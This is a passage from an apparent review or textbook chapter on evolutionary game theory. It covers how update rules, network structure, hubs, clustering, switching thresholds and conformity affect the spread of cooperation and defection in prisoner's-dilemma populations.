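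Results for weak selection don't show what happens when earnings strongly affect who gets copied, as they do in Nowak and May's model. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, ran the same simulations under several rules to separate the effect of the network from that of the rule. They placed 10,000 players, half of them cooperators, on grids with 4, 6 or 8 neighbours and on random networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours. They varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, which gave 1,681 games, and ran each game 100 times.

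In the prisoner's dilemma, the grid's benefit to cooperators practically disappeared under every rule except imitate-the-best. The benefit was robust only in coordination games, where the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) gives figures for Nowak and May's own game on the eight-neighbour grid. The grid helps cooperators up to a T of about 1.7 under imitate-the-best, but only up to about 1.15 under proportional imitation. These figures are for the "weak" version of the dilemma, where S is zero. When S is below zero, the grid helps cooperators even less under proportional imitation.

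The reason is visible at the straight front, where the row of defectors no longer switches together under proportional imitation. Only an occasional defector switches to cooperation, and the defectors on either side can then convert it back and also convert cooperators in the front row. Random copying therefore does much the same damage to cooperation as players revising at different times.

That may be why the order of moves hardly matters here, though it was so important in the dispute with Huberman and Glance. Roca and colleagues got very similar results under proportional imitation whether players revised together or one at a time. A small amount of chance, by contrast, helped cooperators in the mixture of rules from the previous section.

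Roca and colleagues also contradict an earlier study by Christoph Hauert, which concluded that the grid's benefit barely depended on the rule. They object that Hauert stopped after 48 rounds on a grid of 51 by 51 players, although populations of that size need well over a thousand rounds to settle. The objection is strong because chance rules work slowly, and a cluster of cooperators can take a long time to shrink or grow.

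Clustering mattered under all the rules. With four neighbours the grid has no clustering, and it gave much the same results as a random network, but with six or eight neighbours the two differed clearly. Rewiring a few links to create shortcuts changed almost nothing as long as clustering stayed high. Under weak selection, the condition for the giving game depends only on the number of players and neighbours, not on clustering. The simulations with the Fermi rule connect the two findings, because as the noise rose from K = 0.1 to K = 10, the effect of the grid faded and the results came closer to those of a well-mixed population.

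Some noise can help cooperators, though. On the four-neighbour grid, Szabó and colleagues report that cooperators survive only at intermediate values of K. On a lattice of overlapping triangles, they do best with almost no noise, and can then persist at values of T up to 1.5. The researchers also let players copy a neighbour's K along with its move. If some players started with a K at which cooperators could survive, all players ended up with the same K, close to the one that produced the most cooperation.

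### Seven rules on six kinds of population

The simulations by Cimini and Sánchez cover more kinds of network, including two real ones. Their artificial populations had 1,000 players with 10 neighbours on average. The players were arranged in a lattice, a random network or a scale-free network (one in which a few hubs have very many links), or were well mixed, with new random links every round. The real networks were the email contacts of 1,133 people at a university in Tarragona, who had 19 neighbours on average, and a network of 10,679 users of the encryption program PGP, who had fewer than 5 on average.

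Each player started with a randomly drawn probability of cooperating, so about half cooperated in the first round. Every ten rounds, players could revise this probability under one of seven rules. The main results are for T = 1.5, with S = −0.5 or 0.

| Rule | S = −0.5 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation; Fermi rule (β = 0.5) | Mostly full defection; a little cooperation on networks with hubs | Above the starting half on scale-free networks; some on random networks and lattices |
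| Death–birth; imitate-the-best | Cooperation on every fixed network, at a level that varies with the network | The same, at different levels |
| Copy a random neighbour | About half, on every network | About half, on every network |
| Best reply to neighbours' last moves | Full defection on every network | A slowly falling level, higher in larger populations |
| Learning from one's own earnings | A steady level, the same on every network | The same, at a different level |

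The final level depends on the network only under the first four rules, which use neighbours' earnings. When players learn from their own earnings and are satisfied with a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, the level settles between 0.3 and 0.4.

The figures for the payoff-based rules are rough because Cimini and Sánchez averaged ten runs, and in most runs only one or a few of the original probabilities survived, and these differed from run to run. The contrast between the two groups of rules is much more reliable than any single figure.

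Cooperation also did better under death–birth copying than weak selection would suggest. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the game is a giving game with b/c = 3, far below the average of 10 neighbours, yet cooperation survived on every fixed network. This does not contradict the weak-selection condition b/c > k, because earnings here counted in full and half the players cooperated at the start. But it means the condition is a poor guide to how much cooperation remains when earnings strongly affect who is copied.

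Other work supports the finding for rules that ignore neighbours' earnings. In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) tested the best-reply rule on lattices, random networks and networks with hubs, and found nearly the same results on all of them when half the players cooperated at the start. In *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for players who compare their earnings with a personal target and tend to switch when they fall short. Under weak selection, cooperators outnumber defectors if R + S > T + P, whatever the network or mixture of targets. In a prisoner's dilemma T exceeds R and P exceeds S, so defectors are always the majority. Cooperators can do better only if players aim higher when they defect than when they cooperate.

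### Hubs

Hubs account for much of the difference between networks under payoff imitation. When players compare total earnings, a hub usually out-earns its neighbours, so they tend to copy it and it rarely copies them. Cimini and Sánchez use this to explain why cooperation survived on scale-free networks under proportional imitation. A cooperating hub spreads cooperation to its neighbours, and their cooperation keeps its earnings high.

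A defecting hub spreads its move as easily as a cooperating one, but loses its advantage by doing so. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, each with three other links, and everyone follows imitate-the-best at T = 1.5. If only the hub defects, it earns 30 and all 20 neighbours copy it. In the next round it has nobody left to exploit and earns 0. The 20 new defectors each earn 4.5 from their other contacts, which is more than the 4 that an undisturbed cooperator with four neighbours earns, so defection continues to spread. If T were below 4/3, defection would stop at the hub's neighbours. A cooperating hub with 20 cooperating neighbours earns 20 in every round, while a defector with four neighbours can earn at most 6, so defectors linked to the hub copy it.

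In *Hierarchical invasion of cooperation in complex networks*, Vilone, Capraro and Ramasco (2017) studied the reverse process, in which cooperation spreads among defectors. At the start, only players with one particular number of neighbours cooperated. T was 1.4, mutual defection gave a small payoff such as 0.05, and players revised their strategies one at a time under imitate-the-best. In a 1,000-player network where the number of neighbours varied widely, most of the population ended up cooperating when the best-connected players cooperated first. Cooperation spread less when it started with the many players who had only two neighbours, and least when it started with players who had a middling number. On a random network without hubs, cooperation stayed very low wherever it started.

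They also recorded who copied whom. In 98% of switches to cooperation under imitate-the-best, and 69% under proportional imitation, the player who switched copied a better-connected one. On average, the copied player had about seven times as many neighbours as the copier under the first rule and nearly six times as many under the second, whereas the network's structure alone would give a ratio of about 1.6. Vilone and colleagues report the same direction of copying for a rule modelled on moody conditional cooperation.

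In a somewhat less unequal network, however, the final share of cooperators fell towards zero when cooperation started from the very largest hubs, because there were too few of them to support one another. When the researchers fixed the number of first cooperators, every run ended in all cooperation or all defection, and cooperation won only when they had both many neighbours and enough fellow cooperators.

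Under weak selection, a hub's advantage is smaller and depends on how players count earnings. Li, Zhang and colleagues find that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population the more neighbours it has (*Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, 2013). But Wang and colleagues, who average earnings per game, find that hubs slightly hinder cooperation. Among 100 players with six neighbours on average, death–birth copying favoured cooperation only when b/c exceeded about 7.2 on a network with hubs, compared with 6.68 where everyone had exactly six neighbours.

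The threshold also depends on how often hubs revise their choices. According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, the threshold in a large unequal network is close to the average number of neighbours if all players revise equally often, and below that average if the better-connected players revise less often than the rest.

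## Cooperators who switch after a set number of defections

Players who follow a threshold rule ignore earnings, so their choices depend not on the temptation T but on θ, the number of defecting neighbours that makes a player defect. Suppose such players fill the eight-neighbour grid that Nowak and May used, extended infinitely to avoid edge effects. Everyone cooperates at first, except for a few seeds who defect permanently.

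Under these conditions, defectors never return to cooperating. Players who switch in the first round have at least θ seeds as neighbours, and seeds never change, so these players have at least θ defecting neighbours in every later round too. The same then holds for the players who switch because of them. Whether players revise together or one at a time therefore affects how fast defection spreads, but not which players end up defecting. Under imitate-the-best, the order could also determine whether any cooperators survived.

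### From one defecting neighbour to four

At θ = 1, a lone defector eventually makes everyone defect, and after t rounds the defectors fill a square 2t + 1 players wide. Under imitate-the-best, defection never spread beyond a lone defector's eight neighbours when T was below 1.8.

At θ = 2, a lone defector converts no one, because each of its neighbours has only one defecting neighbour. An adjacent pair is enough to spread defection. The four players who neighbour both defectors, two on either side, switch and form a 2×3 block with them. From then on, every player directly facing a side of the block has at least two defecting neighbours and switches. The corners fill in a round later, and the block grows without end. Two defectors that are not adjacent also start unlimited growth if they share a neighbour.

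At θ = 3, the shape of the seed matters more than its size. Suppose three defectors stand in a row. The players directly above and below the middle one touch all three and switch, which makes a cross of five. The players in the corners of the cross now have three defecting neighbours each, so they switch too, which completes a 3×3 block. On each side of the block, the player next to the middle of that side touches three defectors and switches. That gives the players beside it a third defecting neighbour, and the new row fills from the middle outwards. The number of defectors goes from 3 to 5, 9, 13 and 21, and eventually defection spreads to the whole grid.

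Four defectors in a 2×2 block convert no one, because no outsider touches more than two of them. Three defectors in an L-shape convert only the player inside the angle, which completes a 2×2 block and ends the spread. Three defectors on a diagonal also convert no one.

At θ = 4, no finite seed can spread beyond the smallest upright rectangle that encloses it. As long as every defector is inside the rectangle, the defecting neighbours of a player outside it lie in a single row or column, so there are at most three of them. Therefore, no player outside the rectangle can be the first to switch.

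The arrangement of seeds inside the rectangle still matters. If 21 seeds fill two adjacent sides of an 11×11 square, defection spreads to the 45 players in the triangle between these sides, because each has at least four defecting neighbours once the players closer to the corner have switched. Defection then stops spreading, and the other 55 players in the square continue to cooperate. At θ = 3, the same 21 seeds would spread defection to the whole grid.

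| Switching threshold θ | A smallest seed that turns everyone | A seed that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One defector | None |
| 2 | Two defectors with a common neighbour | Any number of defectors, if no two have a common neighbour |
| 3 | Three in a row | A 2×2 block |
| 4 or more | None | Every finite seed |

With a few initial defectors, the final level of cooperation is therefore either close to 1 or 0. On a grid of 400 by 400 players at θ = 3, a 2×2 block of defectors leaves 159,996 of the 160,000 players cooperating, while three defectors in a row leave no cooperators. The model does not settle at a mixture like the one Nowak and May found, with cooperation around 0.318, because a threshold player who has switched to defection never switches back.

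That depends on the seeds being permanent. If three players in a row defect for only one round at θ = 3, everyone is cooperating again two rounds later. A 3×3 block that defects for only one round still grows just as it would from permanent seeds, because even its corner players have three defecting neighbours.

### Morris's contagion threshold

The break between θ = 3 and θ = 4 follows from a general result. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asked when a behaviour that starts in a finite group can spread to an infinite population. His players adopt the behaviour if at least a share q of their neighbours have adopted it. The contagion threshold of a network is the largest q at which some finite group can convert everyone. For the eight-neighbour grid it is 3/8, so a finite group of defectors can convert everyone when θ = 3 but not when θ = 4.

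Morris derives q from payoffs, in a game where players do best by matching their neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma defecting always pays more, so q would be zero. A conditional cooperator behaves as if exploiting a cooperator were worth less than cooperating with one. If V is what exploitation is worth to such a player, and R, P and S are the usual payoffs, Morris's formula gives

q = (R − V) / [(R − V) + (P − S)].

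With the classical payoffs R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player who values exploitation at 2 has q = 1/2 and switches when four of its eight neighbours defect. If the value rises to 2.5, q falls to 1/3 and the player switches at three. With this change, three defectors can take over a grid that would otherwise contain the spread from any finite seed.

The contagion threshold varies between networks. It is 1/4 on the four-neighbour grid, where defection can spread from a finite seed only if θ = 1. On square neighbourhoods it rises with their size, to 5/12 with 24 neighbours and 7/16 with 48. It can never exceed 1/2, because if players switch only when more than half of their neighbours defect, each switch removes more links between defectors and cooperators than it creates. A finite seed starts with a finite number of these links, so the spread must stop. This argument does not cover players who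 switch at exactly half. The outcome then depends on the shape of the network, as in the rectangle proof for θ = 4.

Morris also describes what stops a spread. He calls a group p-cohesive if at least a share p of each member's neighbours are inside it. A group of cooperators never switches if every member has fewer than θ neighbours outside it. The cooperators who remain when a cascade ends always form such a group, since otherwise one of them would switch. On the eight-neighbour grid, all the players above a horizontal line form a 5/8-cohesive group, because those in the front row have five neighbours inside it and three outside. They withstand a row of defectors at θ = 4 but not at θ = 3.

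A finite group of cooperators surrounded by defectors is harder to sustain. The leftmost player in its top row has at most four neighbours in the group, one to the right and three below, so at least four defect. At θ = 4 that player switches, and the same argument then applies to the remaining cooperators, so every such group disappears. At θ = 5, a 4×4 block of cooperators without its corners survives, since each of its twelve members has at most four defecting neighbours.

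This weakness matters when defectors are scattered over the whole grid. The rectangle proof covers only a finite seed. Morris also considers an infinite population in which each player starts with the new behaviour with some probability, however small. For the four-neighbour grid, he reads a result by Lee and Valentinyi as suggesting that the threshold then rises from 1/4 to 1/2. At θ = 2 on that grid, a rectangle of defectors cannot grow by itself, because the players along its sides touch only one defector each. But if there is a scattered defector in the next row, the player beside it has two defecting neighbours and switches, then the next player does, and so on until the whole row along that side has switched. A large rectangle nearly always has such a defector next to it. On a grid of limited size, sparsely scattered defectors may not form a rectangle large enough to start this spread.

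### Cascades on random networks

In a large random network where players have few links, two neighbouring defectors almost never have another neighbour in common. Defection can therefore spread from a small seed only through players who switch after a single neighbour defects. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, calls these players vulnerable. In his model a player switches permanently once a fraction φ of its neighbours have switched, so a player with k neighbours is vulnerable if k is at most 1/φ.

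Let z be the average number of neighbours, pₖ the share of players with k neighbours, and ρₖ the share of those players who are vulnerable. A single defector can set off a large cascade if

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z.

Dividing both sides of the condition by z makes it easier to follow. A link from a defector leads to a player with k neighbours with probability k·pₖ/z, since players with more links are easier to reach. If that player is vulnerable, it defects and exposes its other k − 1 neighbours. The sum divided by z is therefore the average number of players that each exposed player goes on to expose. The chain can keep growing if this average is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

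When φ = 0.18, players with up to five neighbours are vulnerable, and those with six to eleven need two defecting neighbours. If links fall at random, the average number of newly exposed players is z, the average number of neighbours, times the share of players with at most three neighbours. When z is 4, 43% of players have three or fewer neighbours and the product is 1.7, so large cascades can happen. When z is 8, only 4% do, and the product is 0.34. Large cascades are possible when z is between just above 1 and just under 6. Below that range the network is too fragmented for defection to spread far, and above it too few players respond to a single defector.

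Watts checked the condition on simulated networks of 10,000 players, starting each run with one player who had switched. Within this range, the probability of a cascade was about equal to the probability that the starting player was in the main cluster of vulnerable players or next to it. When a cascade did occur, it spread to nearly the whole connected network, because once the vulnerable players have switched, the others begin to have two or three defecting neighbours and switch too.

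Large cascades are therefore rarest in the networks where they spread furthest. Near the upper end of the range, in networks of 1,000 players with an average of 6.14 neighbours, only one of 1,000 trials produced a large cascade, and it spread defection to the entire population. Such a network could withstand hundreds of defectors one after another, then switch entirely to defection because of the next, though nothing obvious would distinguish that defector from the others.

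Cascades occur over a wider range of networks when thresholds vary between players, but over a narrower range when the number of neighbours varies a lot, because the players who are easy to turn also have few links through which to pass defection on. In such networks, however, a seed placed on a hub is much more likely to start a cascade than a seed placed at random. All these results concern a very small seed. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* reports that large cascades occur at any φ if enough players switch at the outset.

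### Widespread disturbance and separate groups

A famine or a recession may push many people scattered across a society into defecting at once. Spencer (2018), in *Clustered Networks Protect Cooperation Against Catastrophic Collapse*, simulated such a shock among conditional cooperators. All players cooperate at first. Then a random fraction of them defects for six rounds regardless of what their neighbours do, before returning to the same rule as everyone else. Spencer counts cooperation as collapsed if fewer than 15% of players cooperate once that share stabilises.

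Her artificial networks began as 5 or 20 separate groups of ten players, all linked to each other within their group. She then redirected a growing share of the links to players picked at random, which lowered the clustering from 1 towards zero. She also used a real network of 1,421 directors of Norwegian companies, with links between those who shared a board.

Spencer's threshold h is the share of neighbours who must cooperate, so a higher h means a lower θ. For a player with nine neighbours, h = 0.5 is equivalent to θ = 5, since five defecting neighbours are enough to make the player switch. Each increase of 0.1 in h lowers θ by one, down to θ = 1 at h = 0.9.

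Once clustering passed a critical level, the size of disturbance needed for a collapse grew almost linearly with it. In networks of 50 players, that level was about 0.35 at h = 0.6 and about 0.75 at h = 0.8. Below it, a fairly modest disturbance destroyed cooperation in all the networks. At very low h, where a few cooperating neighbours are enough to keep a player cooperating, clustering made no difference because cooperation was already hard to destroy. The same pattern held in the Norwegian network and in runs where the disturbance lasted two or four rounds or the groups varied in size.

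The reason is clearest in the two extreme cases. Suppose h = 0.6, so θ = 4, and 40 of 200 players (20%) are disturbed, meaning they defect for six rounds. If the players are in separate groups of ten, a group collapses when at least four of its members are disturbed, which happens in about 12% of groups. In the other groups, the disturbed members go back to cooperating after the six rounds, so no one defects permanently. About 88% of the population still cooperates.

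If every player instead has nine neighbours drawn at random from a large population, about 9% of the undisturbed players will have four or more defecting neighbours in the first round, so the share of defectors rises from 20% to 27%. The share passes a third in the following rounds and keeps climbing. By the time the disturbance ends, well over half the players are defecting, and the disturbed players who look for cooperators find too few. When groups are separate, a local concentration of defectors ends cooperation only in its own group, whereas in a random network it also makes everyone else more likely to defect.

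Spencer repeated the simulations with moody conditional cooperators, whose threshold depends on their own last move. Her base type keeps cooperating if at least 60% of its neighbours cooperated, but after defecting it returns to cooperation only if at least 90% did. An agent with nine neighbours therefore returns only if all nine cooperated. If two members of a separate group defect during the disturbance, neither returns, because each sees the other defecting. The rest of the group goes on cooperating. Her stingy type needs 80% to keep cooperating and never returns after defecting, while her generous type needs 10% to keep cooperating and 40% to return.

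Clustering also protected cooperation among base players. Replacing some of them with stingy players raised the critical level of clustering, to about 0.5 when 40% of players in the network of 200 were stingy. Even with 20% stingy players, a disturbance of 30% destroyed cooperation unless clustering exceeded about 0.7. Replacing base players with generous ones made cooperation harder to destroy, so clustering mattered less as their share grew. In the Norwegian network, clustering already had only a slight protective effect when 20% of players were generous.

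The protective effect also disappears if too many players defect at the start. Spencer simulated five networks of 24 players with five neighbours each, where a player needed four cooperating neighbours to cooperate, so θ = 2. In these runs she counted cooperation as collapsed if it was at 30% or less. When each player had a 45% chance of starting as a defector, cooperation collapsed in 89.5% of runs on separate groups and 99.5% on a random network. With a 20% chance, it collapsed in 11% and 72% of runs. She uses this to argue that some laboratory experiments found no benefit from clustering because too many people defected in the first round.

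These results come from simulations with rules that Spencer chose, in which defectors are scattered evenly over the network. She leaves concentrated disturbances to later work. On the eight-neighbour grid, a handful of defectors can win because they are concentrated.

### When clustering helps defection

Clustering can help defection spread for the same reason it helps any behaviour that needs confirmation from several neighbours. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) is about risky protests, new technologies and fashions, but its rule also describes defection if we read "adopt" as "defect". Centola and Macy placed 40,000 players on the eight-neighbour grid, made one player and its neighbours the first adopters, and redirected a share of the links at random without changing anyone's number of neighbours.

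At θ = 1, a few random links sped up the spread because each one could start a new outbreak far away. At θ = 2, the behaviour spread through the grid with up to about 10% random links, but stopped almost at once above that level. At θ = 3, the limit was about 3%. Here too, every run reached either at least 99% of the players or fewer than 1%.

Centola and Macy explain this by the width of the bridges between neighbourhoods, meaning the number of links that join them. A random link gives a distant player only one defecting neighbour, which is not enough to make that player switch if θ is 2. Rewiring a link also removes one of the parallel links through which neighbours on the grid could together make the next player defect. Some rewiring still speeds up the spread at θ = 2, as long as enough local links remain, because several random links occasionally reach the same neighbourhood.

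Watts's example shows the same contrast. If players switch when 18% of their neighbours defect, those with eight neighbours have θ = 2. On the grid, an adjacent pair of defectors then converts everyone. On a random network with an average of eight neighbours, such a pair has few if any neighbours in common, and defection soon stops spreading.

The apparent contradiction with Spencer comes from how the groups are linked. Her clustered groups have few or no links between them, while the grid's neighbourhoods overlap, so defection can spread from one to the next. In one of Morris's examples, players are arranged in groups of seven along a line, and each is linked to everyone in their own group and to one player in the group on either side. Everyone has eight neighbours, as on the grid, and clustering is 0.54, compared with 0.43 on the grid, yet the contagion threshold is only 1/8. Even if a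 whole group defects, each player in the next group has just one defecting neighbour, so at θ = 2 defection stops there. On the grid, it can spread even at θ = 3.

We therefore cannot predict from the clustering coefficient whether defection will spread. The triangles it counts can lie inside a closed group, where they protect cooperators from outside influence, or between overlapping neighbourhoods, where they help defection spread. Overlapping neighbourhoods help defection spread from a compact seed, while scattered defectors benefit from links that spread their influence evenly. Rao and Huang (2026) found in *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* that triangles can have mixed effects under payoff imitation too. Closed triangles helped small groups of cooperators survive but hindered them from taking over the network.

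The finding about random links may also depend on how strictly players keep to their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that long links speed up the spread when players sometimes switch early. Suppose θ = 2, but a cooperator with one defecting neighbour still has a 1% chance of defecting each round. A random link then occasionally creates a lone defector far from the main outbreak. If this defector has seven or eight cooperating neighbours, there is a 7 or 8% chance each round that one of them also defects, and the two defectors can then take over the area around them.

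That works only if the lone defector keeps defecting in the meantime. In Centola and Macy's runs with noisy thresholds, players could switch back, and random links still slowed the spread and eventually prevented it. Real people rarely follow a sharp threshold, so whether random links speed or slow the spread in human groups probably depends on how readily a defector returns to cooperation.

### Thresholds that fall over time

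θ has been fixed so far, but it can decline gradually as outside conditions worsen, and defection can then increase suddenly. On the eight-neighbour grid, a 3×3 block of defectors converts no cooperators at θ = 4. If everyone's threshold then falls to 3, defection spreads from the same block to the whole grid.

Lera and Haupt (2025), in *Strategic Network Abandonment*, offer a mechanism for such a decline. Their players leave the network rather than defect, as residents leave a town or contributors leave a project. Each player chooses how much effort to put in, and gains more from that effort when its neighbours are active too. The parameter β sets how strongly players depend on one another, and α sets how much they gain from their own effort alone. The value of an outside option rises slowly, and a player leaves once that option is worth at least as much as staying.

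When β is small, only direct neighbours matter, and player j leaves when the number of departed neighbours reaches

θⱼ = (Uⱼ − u) / (α²β), rounded up,

where Uⱼ is what j gains from staying and u is the value of the outside option. With α = 1 and β = 0.05, a player who gains 0.12 more by staying leaves after three neighbours have left. If the outside option improves until the margin is 0.04, a single departure is enough. Large cascades then occur as they do in Watts's model, when enough players with low thresholds form a connected cluster, and an observer who knows the thresholds can find the cluster in advance.

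When β is large, the threshold rule no longer applies. A departure lowers the effort of the neighbours, which lowers the effort of their neighbours, and so on through the network. Lera and Haupt simulated 20 networks of 300 players with strong dependence. Each network shrank gradually for a long time and then collapsed all at once. The collapse came at a different value of the outside option in each network, although all had the same parameters. Their measure of how strongly the network amplifies a shock declined smoothly up to the collapse, so it did not indicate that the collapse was near. In a direct comparison, a network with weak dependence lost its players in abrupt steps, while one with strong dependence shrank more smoothly, so a smooth decline does not show that a network is safe from collapse.

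They argue that strong dependence is usual, because empirical estimates of β typically lie between 0.2 and 0.5, and that simple threshold rules cover only a small part of real behaviour. The studies they cite measured peer influence in settings such as education, not choices in a prisoner's dilemma. A player who sees only whether the neighbours cooperated cannot respond to changes further away in the network until they alter a neighbour's move, so the local rule still describes that player better.

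## Populations that follow both payoff and the majority

In the models so far, players either always base their changes of strategy on earnings or ignore earnings entirely. Real people may copy a successful neighbour on one occasion and follow the majority of their neighbours on another, and some may care more about earnings than others. In models that mix the two motives, following the majority can rescue cooperation on a grid but destroy it on a network with hubs.

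### Imitate-the-best mixed with random copying

In the simplest mixture, each time a player revises its move, it copies a random neighbour with probability q, whatever that neighbour earned (the voter model), and otherwise applies imitate-the-best. For Ada on the four-neighbour grid, with T between 1 and 2, the chance of defecting is then 1 − 0.75q with one defecting neighbour and 0.75q with three. At q = 0.3, these are about 78% and 23%. She is more likely to defect with three defecting neighbours than with one only when q is above two thirds.

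In *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation*, Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014) simulated this rule among 3,000 players. They used random networks with an average of about 5 or 8.5 neighbours and a scale-free network with an average of about 5. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator, T, was 1.4, a cooperator earned nothing from a defector, and the payoff for mutual defection, P, ranged from 0 to 0.5.

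With imitate-the-best alone, such networks generally stop changing, sometimes with both moves still present. With random copying added, most settings led to consensus, with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. In those settings, the average share of cooperators over many runs is the chance that everyone ends up cooperating. At P = 0.05, this chance rose slightly when q rose above zero, then fell towards zero as q approached 1.

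The exception was when P was low and q was high, and cooperators and defectors kept replacing one another. A finite population must reach consensus eventually, but the time it took grew exponentially with population size. By the growth rates that Vilone and colleagues fitted at P = 0.05, every additional thousand players multiplies that time by about 25 on a random network and 45 on a scale-free one.

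A little random copying helps cooperators here, much as it did on the grid of Roca and colleagues, by disturbing the borders between cooperators and defectors. It has no effect inside a cluster, where neighbours all make the same move. The benefit is limited to certain settings. In a well-mixed population, defection always won. When Vilone and colleagues replaced imitate-the-best with proportional imitation, cooperation won at most 15% of runs, and random copying only reduced its chances.

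They also recorded how players responded to their neighbours at q = 0.3 and P = 0, before the runs had settled. After cooperating, a player was more likely to cooperate again the more of its neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, it rarely cooperated, whatever its neighbours had done. This is the pattern of moody conditional cooperation, although no player in the model follows that rule. A likely reason defectors rarely switched is that a defector surrounded by cooperators earns too much to copy anyone under imitate-the-best, so only random copying can make it cooperate again, at most 30% of the time. These runs later reached full cooperation, unlike the experiments with people. Still, we can't infer which rule players follow from this pattern of responses alone.

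### How conformity differs from conditional cooperation

When a player copies a random neighbour, the chance of copying a move is proportional to how many neighbours make it. Conformity favours common moves more strongly, because a conformist adopts whichever move most of its neighbours make. This rule is easy to confuse with conditional cooperation, since both rules ignore earnings and make a cooperator defect when enough neighbours defect.

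Conformists and conditional cooperators differ in how many neighbours must defect before they do. Suppose a player has eight neighbours, three of whom defected. A conformist cooperates, because the other five are a majority, but a conditional cooperator with θ = 2 defects. If six defected, a conformist defects, while a conditional cooperator with θ = 7 still cooperates. The two rules coincide only when the threshold is half the neighbours, and even then they may treat a tie differently.

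Conformity also has no built-in preference for either move. If every cooperator became a defector and vice versa, conformists would make the opposite choices. Conformity therefore preserves whichever move is common locally, and something else has to determine which move that is. A conditional cooperator, by contrast, is biased towards defection if θ is low and towards cooperation if θ is high.

In a well-mixed population, that is a serious obstacle for cooperators. Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009), in *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, let each player conform with probability α and otherwise use proportional imitation. In the one-parameter game, the share of cooperators x then changes at the rate

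x(1 − x) [α(2x − 1) − (1 − α)(T − 1)x / T].

The first term in the brackets is the pull of the majority, which favours cooperators if their share x is above one half. The second is the effect of the defectors' higher earnings. Full cooperation can resist a few defectors if α is greater than (T − 1)/(2T − 1), or 0.25 at T = 1.5. But for cooperation to spread, cooperators must start above a threshold share, found by setting the brackets to zero. At T = 1.5, this threshold is 82% of the population if α is 0.3 and 60% if α is 0.5, and it is never below one half.

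Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, found the same dependence on the starting share in groups of 30. They also modelled populations divided into groups and concluded that, contrary to what others had claimed, conformity on the whole hinders cooperation. In an experiment by van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), however, groups of people who attended to what was common cooperated considerably more than groups who attended to success (*Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*). The model allows for this result if most people cooperate at the start, because conformity then preserves cooperation while payoff imitation reduces it.

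### Straight borders on a grid

Cooperators on a grid need a majority only in each other's neighbourhoods, not in the whole population. In *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) made a fixed share of the players on a four-neighbour grid conformists, while the rest used the Fermi rule with little noise. Cooperators died out when T exceeded 1.037 if there were no conformists, but dominated up to a T of about 1.5 if there were enough.

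Conformists protect a cluster by keeping its border straight. A player on a straight border makes the same move as three of its four neighbours, so a conformist there keeps its move. A lone defector among conformist cooperators converts nobody, however much it earns, because each of its neighbours still has three cooperating neighbours. If the defector is a conformist, it returns to cooperation.

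All this protects clusters of defectors equally well. To see how cooperators gain ground, suppose the border has a single step in it. The cooperator at the corner of the step has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, while the defector beside it also has two and earns 2T. If both are conformists, each faces a tie and switches with probability one half, so the step wanders along the border and neither side gains on average. If the defector follows payoffs instead, it may copy the cooperator behind the border, who earns 3. If the cooperator follows payoffs, it may copy the defector, who earns 2T. Under the Fermi rule, the switch to cooperation is the likelier of the two when

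3 − 2T > 2T − 2, or T < 1.25.

This estimate by Szolnoki and Perc counts only the most common changes and assumes that few players follow payoffs, so it is lower than the 1.5 in their simulations. It still explains why the best results needed a majority of conformists and a minority of other players. When everyone conformed, half the runs ended in full cooperation and half in full defection.

Conformity's benefit to cooperation may depend on players being unable to abandon it. Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas*, let players copy a neighbour's way of learning as well as its move, and players were more likely to copy neighbours who earned more. Letting players switch in this way expanded cooperation in two milder games. Deep in the prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperator's payoff against a defector (S)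 is negative, it gave no extra help, and cooperators soon died out. Yet Szolnoki and Perc had found that a fixed share of conformists sustained cooperation on the grid even in the giving game, where S is also negative.

### Hubs that follow their neighbours

Under payoff imitation, hubs tend to help cooperation, because only a cooperating hub keeps its lead in earnings. Conformity can cancel that advantage.

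Peña and colleagues followed the best-connected player of a scale-free network whose players had eight neighbours on average, at T = 1.35. In a run without conformity, this hub began as a defector. The share of cooperators around it fell to about 30%, its earnings dropped, and it copied a cooperator. Its neighbours then followed, and most kept cooperating. In a run with conformity (α = 0.1), the hub began as a cooperator. Many of its neighbours defected in the first rounds, as usually happens when cooperators start out scattered at random. Around round 100 the hub conformed to them, and soon no cooperators remained near it.

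Szolnoki and Perc describe the opposite case, a conformist hub that is already defecting. Once its neighbours have copied it, they form a defecting majority, so the hub has no reason to change even though it now earns almost nothing. Conformity keeps defection in place wherever defectors gain an early majority around the hubs. When Peña and colleagues started runs with 45% cooperators instead of 55%, the outcome on scale-free networks could change drastically. On rings, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, conformity helped cooperators even when they started in the minority.

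Cooperation therefore depends on which players conform. *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016) compared ways of choosing the conformists, using earnings averaged per game. Cooperation was highest when players with few neighbours conformed. When hubs conformed, it was lower than when conformists were chosen at random. Hubs that follow payoffs can try out the more successful move, and their conformist neighbours then copy it, forming large, uniform groups.

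Some runs can end in cooperation and others in defection even without conformity. In *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks*, Pereda and Muller (2026) had every player imitate by payoff, using the Fermi rule, and let vigilant neighbours reduce what a defector could gain from a cooperator. On one network with hubs, at a baseline T of 1.6, 57.5% of runs ended with more than 80% of players cooperating and 41.5% with fewer than 20%, depending on how the hubs had started.

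### Public goods on three networks

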